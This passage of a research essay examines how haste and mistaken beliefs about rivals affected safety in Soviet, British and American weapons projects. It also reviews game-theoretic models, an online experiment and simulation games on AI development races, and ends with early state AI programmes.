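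The calculation also assumes that *p* is an honest estimate. If analysts believe a threat has a 5% chance of being real but report 15% to be safe, a government with a threshold of 1/11 (about 9%) will sprint when it should wait. Its leaders already allowed for the danger of missing a real threat when they set the threshold so low, and the analysts have allowed for it again without telling them.

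## Did haste make weapons projects less safe?

Haste almost certainly made some state weapons projects less safe. The best evidence of skipped precautions comes from the explosion of a Soviet R-16 missile on its launch pad in 1960, but the commander had been hurrying to fly it before a Soviet holiday, not to meet a deadline set by a rival. At Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, fear of the United States clearly caused the hurry, but much of the harm had other causes. Britain's reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 is harder to classify because the British government was hurrying largely to win an ally's cooperation.

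None of these projects had a commercial competitor, so they can show that a state monopoly does not prevent haste. But writers on the subject remember them because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how much haste adds to the risk of an accident. That estimate would require hurried projects that went well and unhurried ones that went wrong. One of the unhurried failures happened in March 1980 at Plesetsk in northern Russia, where a rocket exploded during fuelling and killed about 50 people. The Soviets had flown that type of rocket for years, and the launch was routine.

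### Mayak

The Soviet Union had a small atomic programme before Hiroshima. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts its size in 1943 at about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. By then a spy had passed Moscow a summary of Britain's MAUD report. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied details of the plutonium bomb. Stalin therefore knew a good deal about the American project while it was under way, but he was at war with Germany and ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, after the Americans had used the bomb. He put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge.

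This time the rival really was ahead. Fuchs had also reported how much bomb material the American plants were making, so Moscow had some idea of the size of the American lead. Espionage also helped shorten that lead. According to Ord, Soviet physicists had assumed that a reactor should contain an even mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows the neutrons, and learned from stolen information that this was wrong. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that uranium captured in Germany saved about another year.

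In June 1946 the Soviet government ordered a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948, but this deadline proved impossible to meet. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of people who lived in Mayak's closed city, reports that construction of the Mayak plant began in November 1945, its first reactor started in June 1948, and it extracted its first weapons-grade plutonium in February 1949. The Soviets tested their bomb that August.

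This badly harmed the people who worked there. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* reports that their average external dose was around 200 milligrays a year or higher until 1953, roughly ten times the usual modern limit for radiation workers. Some people accumulated up to 10 grays over a long period. Less than half that dose can kill if received all at once. Workers also breathed in plutonium dust, most heavily between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators. Of the 22,377 workers covered by *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, 43 had suffered acute radiation sickness.

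Medical researchers usually attribute these doses to ignorance. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes them to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials, and *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* adds poor technology and protective equipment. But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because the plant monitored its workers' exposure from the start. Managers could see that the doses were high, even if doctors did not yet know the effects of years of such exposure.

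The clearest case of the schedule making work more dangerous comes from January 1949, when corroded aluminium tubes forced the staff to shut down the only working reactor. The safer course was to write off the uranium inside it, but the Soviet Union had very little more, and replacing it would have delayed a bomb that was being rushed because of the American one. The managers knowingly chose the quicker and more dangerous method, which was to have workers pull out the highly radioactive fuel and sort it for reuse. Kurchatov went into the reactor hall himself.

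But the Americans had also built their plutonium plant at Hanford in a great hurry, and their workers received much lower doses, so haste alone cannot explain what happened at Mayak. Beria's managers worked under threat of punishment, prisoners built much of the site, and employees could not easily refuse a dangerous job or leave. Doses at Mayak also began to fall after 1953, the year Stalin died and his successors arrested Beria, even though the arms race was speeding up. Both plants, however, polluted their surroundings heavily. By one estimate, each released more than 200 million curies of radioactive material over about four decades, twice as much as the Chernobyl accident.

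Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak discharged about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that many villages used for drinking water. About 28,000 people lived along its banks. Secrecy added to the harm, because officials could not properly warn the villagers without revealing what the plant was. Haste may explain why Mayak opened without a better way to handle its waste. But in late 1951 the managers began sending most of the worst waste to a nearby lake, and plutonium production continued. The lake also became dangerously contaminated, but the change suggests that they could have diverted this waste from the river earlier without losing much time.

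In September 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling failed, contaminating a large area downwind. The race to build the first Soviet bomb had ended eight years earlier, so it could only have been a distant cause of the explosion.

### Windscale

Britain began its own bomb project after the United States stopped sharing atomic information with it in 1946. Ministers worried about the Soviet Union, but they also resented depending on the Americans. That October, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued for a British bomb partly because of how his American counterpart had just talked to him.

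Engineers built two reactors, known as piles, to make plutonium at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. The first began operating in October 1950 and the second in June 1951. Each was a large block of graphite with channels for uranium fuel in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel and then up a tall chimney.

The designers had not properly allowed for the energy that builds up in graphite when neutrons knock carbon atoms out of place in the crystal. This energy can later escape suddenly as heat. After an unexplained rise in temperature in 1952, the operators began to release the energy deliberately from time to time by heating the graphite gently until the atoms slipped back into place. Haste contributed to this problem, since Britain was building full-size reactors before its scientists understood the material. American secrecy also contributed, because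 the physicist Eugene Wigner had predicted the effect during the Manhattan Project.

In 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and the piles had to make materials they weren't designed to produce. One was tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which the operators made by putting cartridges of lithium and magnesium into the piles. The lithium absorbed neutrons that the piles needed to keep running. To compensate, engineers used slightly enriched uranium and trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans, so the cans absorbed fewer neutrons but also shed less heat. The lithium and magnesium cartridges burned easily. The operators also waited longer between heat treatments, so more energy built up in the graphite before each one.

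Britain's deadline for building a hydrogen bomb came from the prospect of a ban on nuclear tests. Governments were discussing a ban by 1957, and it might have come into force before Britain had a working bomb. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, wanted one soon so that Washington would treat Britain as a partner again. The bomb was meant to deter the Soviet Union, but British officials did not think they could get ahead of the Soviets, and no report of Soviet progress set their timetable. They cared most about the gap they perceived between Britain and the United States.

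On 7 October 1957 the operators of the first pile began another heat treatment. The next morning their instruments suggested that the graphite was cooling too soon, so they raised the reactor's power a second time. The thermometers were positioned for normal running, not for this procedure, and parts of the core were hotter than the readings showed. On 10 October the staff looked into the channels and saw fuel glowing red. They pushed out what they could to make a firebreak and tried carbon dioxide, which did nothing. On the morning of 11 October they pumped in water, at the risk of an explosion, then shut off the air, and the fire went out.

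The government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths run to about 100, though studies of local people and workers suggest that the real toll was lower. The toll would probably have been higher without the filters at the top of the chimneys. Although the project was hurried and the chimneys were already going up, the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on this expensive precaution, and people at the site called the filters "Cockcroft's folly".

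An inquiry led by William Penney reported on 26 October. It blamed the fire mainly on the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast, probably bursting a fuel can. It also found that the operators had inadequate instruments and no proper manual for the procedure, and that responsibilities at Windscale were badly divided.

Penney's findings were about equipment and management, and a poorly run reactor could have caught fire without any deadline. Still, the demand for bomb material had led to changes in the fuel and a smaller margin for error, and it gave managers a reason not to stop and install better instruments. Penney was an awkward choice to judge how much this mattered, because he ran the laboratory that was waiting for the material.

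Macmillan withheld the full report because he was trying to win the Americans' confidence and feared the report would damage it. He published a summary that put more of the blame on the operators, and the full report did not become public until 1988. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957, four weeks after the fire, and signed the agreement it wanted with the United States the following July. Officials who judged the programme by its main purpose could have concluded that hurrying had worked.

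### The R-16 explosion

In 1960 the Soviet Union had good reason to want a new ICBM. Its few SS-6s took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch, according to KPI, a technical university in Kyiv. Soviet commanders knew that they were behind the United States, although American voters were hearing that the Soviets were ahead. The R-16, designed by Mikhail Yangel, used fuels that could stay in the missile much longer, but they were poisonous and corrosive, and ignited on contact with each other.

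Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, chaired the commission in charge of the R-16 tests. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, which draws on documents and survivors' memories, Nedelin and Yangel hoped to launch the first R-16 before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and Yangel sent the missile to Tyuratam with many technical problems unsolved.

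The crew fuelled the missile on 23 October and soon found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute. About 150 people stayed on the pad, though everyone who was not needed should have left. That evening a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of membranes, the seals that kept the fuel out of the pipes to the engines. The missile could now stand fuelled for no more than two days. The crew had no procedure for draining it, and it could not be flown once drained.

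General Konstantin Gerchik, the head of the test range, later claimed that his team had proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, but that their superiors had refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance to do such things in a nuclear war. If so, he was using the threat of war to dismiss a precaution during a test of a missile that was nowhere near ready for use.

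The crew repaired the missile on the pad while it was full of fuel. On 24 October, after another delay, Nedelin came out to the pad and sat within 20 metres of the missile. Witnesses recalled that the Kremlin called at least twice that day to ask when it would fly. To save time, technicians were testing the missile while preparing it for launch, and they had already switched on its batteries when someone noticed that a sequencing switch was in the wrong position. As the switch turned back to zero, it started the second-stage engine, and the flame burned through the fuel tank below. The planned launch was still half an hour away, and about 250 people were around the missile.

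Nedelin died. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with two engineers, who apparently hoped to talk him into another postponement.

Nobody knows exactly how many people the explosion killed. The official list, signed within days, gave 74 dead and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 people who died later and two bodies that searchers found outside the site, which makes 92. A state commission in 1994 counted only four later deaths, for a total of 78. Boris Chertok, a rocket designer who wrote a history of the programme, put the number at 126, and The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. A figure of 300, attributed to the spy Oleg Penkovsky, is probably much too high.

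Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other families to say their relatives had died the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster* describes the first Soviet article to admit the truth, which appeared in April 1989. The Americans had photographed the damaged pad from a satellite within weeks of the explosion. Secrecy also made the rescue harder because officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients.

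The official investigators blamed the design of the control system and said the managers had been too confident in the missile. The wiring fault might have caused a fire in an unhurried programme too. The fire killed so many people because they were standing beside a fuelled missile, against the rules, and the officers responsible for those rules did not feel able to enforce them on their own commander.

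Rivalry with the United States explains why the Soviets were building the R-16, and Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles gave him a reason to want it quickly, but the rivalry does not explain the November date. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which draws on Chertok, the work was ahead of schedule. This was a first test flight, so a few more weeks could hardly have affected the military balance. Nedelin's haste also failed to get the missile flying by November. The R-16 first flew successfully on 2 February 1961, more than three months after the explosion.

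### A check that a hurried project did make

The Manhattan Project considered at least some dangers. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to fuse more nuclei, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, the physicist he then reported to. Compton recalled after the war that he had thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending human life. By his own account, a senior manager was prepared to lose the race rather than run this risk, even though many of the project's scientists believed Germany was ahead. But this was easier to say once the war was over.

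The theorists recalculated immediately. Hans Bethe found a runaway reaction extremely unlikely, and work on the bomb continued. A fuller report by Teller and two colleagues survives from August 1946, a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain its method. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, and a fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The report called the ratio of the two the safety factor:

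*S* = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

Ignition requires *S* to fall below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller and his colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, including that each fusion released the largest possible amount of energy. Under these assumptions, *S* fell at higher temperatures but always stayed above 1. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

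In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge built an accelerator and used it to measure these reactions. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less easily than the report had assumed. No one told the physicists what the measurements were for.

This is good evidence that a state project can examine a catastrophic risk while it is racing. But the check was easy to make. A few theorists could do it on paper in 1942, before Los Alamos had opened and three years before there was enough material for a bomb, and there is no sign that it delayed anything. Measuring the reaction, which was slower and more expensive, had to wait until after the war. Compton and Oppenheimer never had to choose between getting an answer they needed and meeting a target date, as Nedelin did when his officers asked to drain the missile.

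It is also unclear what level of risk they would have accepted. After interviewing Compton, the writer Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, but notes that Compton apparently never corrected the story.

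Ord is not convinced that the scientists managed the risk well. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and people who badly wanted the bomb were judging whether it was safe to test. He suggests that the project could have asked a second group to work on the problem independently, or assigned a team to argue against going ahead. Neither had to break secrecy or take long.

Ord cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954 as evidence that such scientists could make serious mistakes. Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 5 million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as powerful, because a form of lithium that the designers had treated as inert took part in the reaction. The designers had worked on their calculation for longer than the theorists of 1942 had worked on theirs, and they knew more about fusion.

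The Castle Bravo designers needed their calculation to give an accurate prediction, whereas Teller and his colleagues needed only an upper limit and had left room for error. But an upper limit covers only the reactions that somebody has thought of. Wiescher and Langanke point out that Teller and his colleagues did not consider one reaction in their 1946 report, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. This reaction could not have set the air on fire, but by the 1960s weapons tests had roughly doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

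## What do models and experiments say about racing on uncertain knowledge?

Researchers have built mathematical models of races, paid people to compete in one online, and run role-playing games about AI. They use these methods because nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project with better intelligence about Germany to see whether its managers would have worked more carefully. The methods let researchers change one thing at a time, but they leave out most of what a real government does.

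### Why a small lead makes for low safety

Several later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams competing to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how fast it could progress without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster equally bad for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

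Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. This means a team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable each of them is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level *s* and the other team accepts defeat, the loser can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. To win instead, the team behind has to choose a safety level more than *D* below the leader's, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − *D*. Cutting corners is worthwhile if

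*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D* is larger than *e*. If it were any more careful, the other team would choose a lower safety level and win, while being less careful would add risk for no benefit. The probability of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*.

With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8. The team behind expects a payoff of 0.4 from accepting defeat and slightly less from winning, so it has no reason to reduce safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the team behind would expect 0.45 from losing and almost 0.5 from winning, so it would try to win. A lead of only 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

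Armstrong and colleagues mention that information about capabilities could be fuzzy, but they do not model this, so the following example goes beyond their paper. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead, but both teams believe the lead is 0.1. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.8, which raises the probability of disaster from 20% to 80%. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because it would have won anyway. The result is the same if only the leader is mistaken, because at a safety level of 0.2 it wins whatever its rival does.

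The table adds other mistakes, all with an enmity (*e*) of 0.5. Some rows depend on the safety level the trailing team chooses. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) worked out that in this kind of race the trailing team chooses 1 − *e* times the leader's level.

| Real position of the stronger team | What both teams believe | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
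|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ahead | 0.4 ahead | stronger team | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 ahead | 0.1 ahead | stronger team | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 ahead | 0.1 behind | stronger team | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 ahead | 0.4 behind | stronger team | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 ahead | 0.1 ahead | stronger team | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 ahead | 0.4 ahead | weaker team | 0.4 | 60% |

A mistaken belief does the most harm here when it makes the race look close. A team that thinks it is far behind takes fewer risks than one that thinks it is just behind, because cutting corners seems less likely to help it win. The Manhattan Project does not fit this pattern well, because many of its scientists hurried even though they thought Germany might be two years ahead.

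The last row shows the opposite error, in which the stronger team is complacent and loses. In the model, this hurts the stronger team less than underestimating its lead. Even at an enmity of 1, complacency lowers its expected payoff by 0.1, while believing that a lead of 0.4 is only 0.1 lowers it by 0.3. Haste can itself cause the catastrophe in this model, but officials usually fear complacency more, and American estimators in the Cold War also thought it the worse mistake.

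These numbers can't be converted into months or years, and the model assumes that every team believes the danger is real. A government that dismissed the risk of disaster would see no reason to take safety precautions, however large its lead.

Enmity affects safety as much as the lead does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same formula to a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits, which would make losing less harmful. If such a pledge halved enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, a lead of 0.1 would give a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

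### Is it safer to know how the rival is doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. To calculate an average risk, they drew each capability at random from a range starting at 0. Capability usually decides the race when the range is wide, but cutting corners often does when it is narrow.

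With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, there is still no risk if the teams know nothing, but the risk is higher when each knows only its own capability (56%) than when both know everything (42%). They concluded that more information generally makes a race more dangerous.

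This surprising result is easy to misapply. The teams that know nothing are safe because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would win them the race, and they know that their rivals cannot tell either. American physicists in 1942, by contrast, knew a good deal about their own progress and, where they lacked information about Germany, assumed the worst plausible case.

The model also makes the winner too predictable, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their version, two states choose safety levels in the same way, but a state whose score is higher by *g* wins with probability

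1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*mg*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a state with a score 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time. If *m* is 10 it wins 73% of the time, and if *m* is 50 it almost always wins. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of winning.

They compared the same three conditions. A race in which no state knows either side's capability is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own. If states also learn their rival's capability, those that are far apart take fewer risks, because the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little hope of catching up, but those that are close cut corners on safety severely.

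Which effect dominates depends mainly on decisiveness. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so openness is safer than secrecy. When a small advantage nearly always wins and enmity is high, close rivals become so reckless that secrecy is safer. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, secrecy becomes safer when *m* reaches 6. At that point a score 0.1 higher wins only about 65% of the time, so openness can be more dangerous even when the outcome of the race is far from certain.

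Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure which approach will work, and to rise towards the end. If they are right, governments should share information about their progress early and be more careful about sharing it later. This would be hard to follow, because officials would have to know how close the technology was to completion and could be wrong. A government that believed too readily in rapid, certain progress would cut corners for no reason.

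Their model first assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests, each has less reason to be careful, because its caution partly benefits the other. When neither state knows anything, enmity is 1 and both states contribute equally to the danger, the safety level falls by half unless it was already at its maximum.

They illustrate the model with four historical cases, of which the space race fits best. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and its own satellite project was running late. After the Soviets publicly launched Sputnik, Eisenhower gave the project a higher priority. An American satellite test failed in December 1957, and the first success came early the next year. Accurate information about a close rival thus produced haste. South Africa is their example of secrecy preventing a race. It built its first nuclear weapon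 in 1979 and had six by 1990, but its rivals did not start their own programmes in response because they did not know how far it had got.

Their use of the missile gap is less convincing. They treat it as a case of private information and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by revealing how few missiles it had. But in the private-information version of their model, a state still knows the true odds of facing a strong or a weak rival, and American analysts had those odds badly wrong. The American build-up also continued after satellites showed how small the Soviet force was. Finally, the United States bought more missiles because of the gap, while the model is about building less safe ones.

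They also cite the first atomic test as a case of putting speed before safety, because the project went ahead despite Edward Teller's fear of igniting the atmosphere. They don't mention that calculations in 1942 had already addressed this fear.

### When the side that is behind gambles

In these models each side chooses its safety level once, but in practice a government can also wait until it understands a technology better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. They found that the side that is behind deploys the unsafe version only if it is both very hostile to its rival and capable enough to have a real chance of winning, and otherwise holds back.

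A simplified calculation, using the same payoffs as before, shows why it needs both. Suppose a state expects to lose for certain if it waits, and that its rival will then succeed safely. Waiting is worth 1 − *e*. If it deploys an unsafe version now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses as before. The gamble is worth *w* + (1 − *w* − *d*)(1 − *e*), which is more than waiting if

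*ew* > (1 − *e*)*d*.

At an enmity of 0.5, the state gambles if it is more likely to win than to cause a disaster. At 0.8, it gambles even if a disaster is almost four times as likely as a win. At 0.2, it gambles only if a win is more than four times as likely as a disaster. A state with no chance of winning never gambles, however high its enmity.

This changes the conclusion about close races. Stafford and colleagues found that when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a shrinking lead always makes the leader less careful. A state that has caught up can hope to win later with a safer version, so it has less reason to take risks now. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up increases the risk, because the laggard starts to use a technology it would not otherwise have used.

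They also found that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk. If both sides have been holding back because a weapon is too risky, a partial improvement may lead them to deploy it. Each deployment is then less risky, but the larger number of deployments may outweigh that reduction.

A state's mistaken belief that it is behind could therefore do a lot of damage or very little, depending on how far behind it thinks it is and how much it fears losing. This is an inference because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the model assumes that each side knows how far the other has got.

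### A race played for money

Models show what perfectly rational players would do, but people may behave differently. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

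Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the game. The probability of a setback equalled a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set this maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

These rules gave players an incentive to choose Unsafe. If both players always chose Safe in a nine-round game, each earned 59 units. A player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe won outright. Even in the 90% group, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player earned about 99 units on average. But if both players in that group always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7 units.

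Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round onward, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. Results from the gambling task did not predict how often people chose Unsafe.

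The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simplest analysis that included earlier moves, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. In fuller analyses, the odds were a little under twice as high among players who had just chosen Safe themselves. In the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, the effect was smaller still and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

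The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In the fuller analyses, being ahead went with safer play when both players had just chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead went with less safe play. These results are hard to interpret partly because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so a player's position is partly a result of the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

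Fernández Domingos and Han say that they found these patterns by exploring the data and that the patterns do not establish causes. They also built a model in which players use one of four simple strategies, such as starting with Safe and then copying the opponent. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the groups, but they designed it after seeing how people had played, so it needs a test on new data.

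The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition added to the risk. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, so a country would have to fear its rival's carelessness as well as its own. The experiment did not test how people would respond to that. Most importantly for the question of mistaken fear, the players were individuals who could see their opponent's last move and both players' true positions. If people do copy a rival's unsafe choices, a false report of such a choice might have the same effect, but no player received one.

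### Simulation games

In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, teams representing the United States, China and large technology companies race to develop AI that would transform society. They can keep research and other actions secret from one another, so they often have to guess how far a rival has got, unlike the players in the online experiment. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

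In most games the state players raced through companies, by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships. In a large minority of games the states competed directly, which often required taking over companies first. Both sides spied heavily, and teams that had led for most of the game sometimes found near the end that a rival had stolen their research. In quite a few games the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think these players felt justified because they saw the other side's success as a threat to their own country's existence.

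In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back, but only if it can rely on the other to do the same.

No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of an immediate safety concern, although the person running the game almost always offered this choice. Some players paused before the technology reached that stage, and those games often ended better. Company players were generally more careless about safety than state players, and people playing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those playing the American one.

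Many of the players already knew about the dangers of AI. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, which makes their refusal to delay more striking. But they played for only a few hours, under rules that set out how to win, and with nothing real at stake. Most were from Europe or the United States, so the way they played the Chinese government is weak evidence of how the real one would act.

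The way the findings were collected also makes them less reliable. The three people who ran the games had helped to design them, and they used dice to help decide the results of many actions. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mainly on memory. The games are useful for suggesting what might go wrong, such as an attack by the losing side, but they cannot show how likely it is.

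### Testing a mistaken belief

Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and too little into safety, but their model does not include such a state. Researchers could test the idea on individuals fairly easily by running an online race and telling some players that their opponent was further ahead than they really were. In *Intelligence Rising*, whoever runs the game knows about every team's secret research. They could ask each team to write down its estimate of its rivals every turn, then see whether the teams with the worst estimates took the most risks.

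Neither test would reproduce a mistaken belief held by a real organisation. RAND's analysts had a sponsor, the Air Force, with a budget to defend, and secrecy rules kept their colleague Daniel Ellsberg from correcting their mistake. A player in an online race has no such sponsor or colleague. None of these models, experiments or games tests how such an organisation acts on a false estimate, or whether it slows down when someone corrects it.

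## Which state AI projects have been justified by a rival's progress?

In October 1981 Japanese officials and researchers told an international conference in Tokyo that they planned to build a new kind of computer that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary speech. Japan's trade ministry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project the following year. Japanese companies were then overtaking American ones in memory chips, so American computer scientists took the plan seriously. In their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national response.

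In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. It planned to spend $600 million in the first five years and ended up spending about $1 billion over ten. DARPA promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. DARPA officials had already wanted a larger computing programme, but Japan's Fifth Generation computer project helped them persuade Congress to fund it. Fear of Japan therefore probably affected the programme's size and timing more than whether it existed at all.

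Japan spent less than half as much, about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million). By the time the project ended in 1992, its researchers had linked hundreds of processors into machines that could make more than 100 million logical inferences a second, near the bottom of the range they had aimed for. But nobody could hold a conversation with these machines, and few people wanted to buy them because ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly. The ministry gave the software away. DARPA also fell short of its most ambitious promises. Its driverless vehicle drove slowly along a test road in Colorado, and by the end of the 1980s the agency had dropped it and was spending more on fast parallel computers.

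Americans overestimated the Fifth Generation project even though its researchers published their plans and invited foreign colleagues to visit. Nobody in Tokyo or Washington knew whether computers built around formal logic would turn out to be intelligent. The mistake cost money but probably did not reduce safety, because the computers of the 1980s could do little damage by themselves. The case shows that a rival's announcement can help to launch a state AI programme, but it is weak evidence of how haste would affect a more dangerous one.

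### From Japan to China

In 2017 China felt behind in AI. That May AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the top Chinese player of the board game Go. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, reports in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment" and that two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

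The Chinese plan then alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in the same year, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The US government's response was modest at first. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, urged a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion in 2024, up from about $800 million in 2021. The 2024 request was around 2% of what a crash program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost.

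In October 2022 the Biden administration tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In principle, this could have given American developers more time for safety work. But according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the restrictions, together with China's own ambitions, led the Chinese chip industry to develop faster.

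### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that the US government would have to take charge of building superintelligence.

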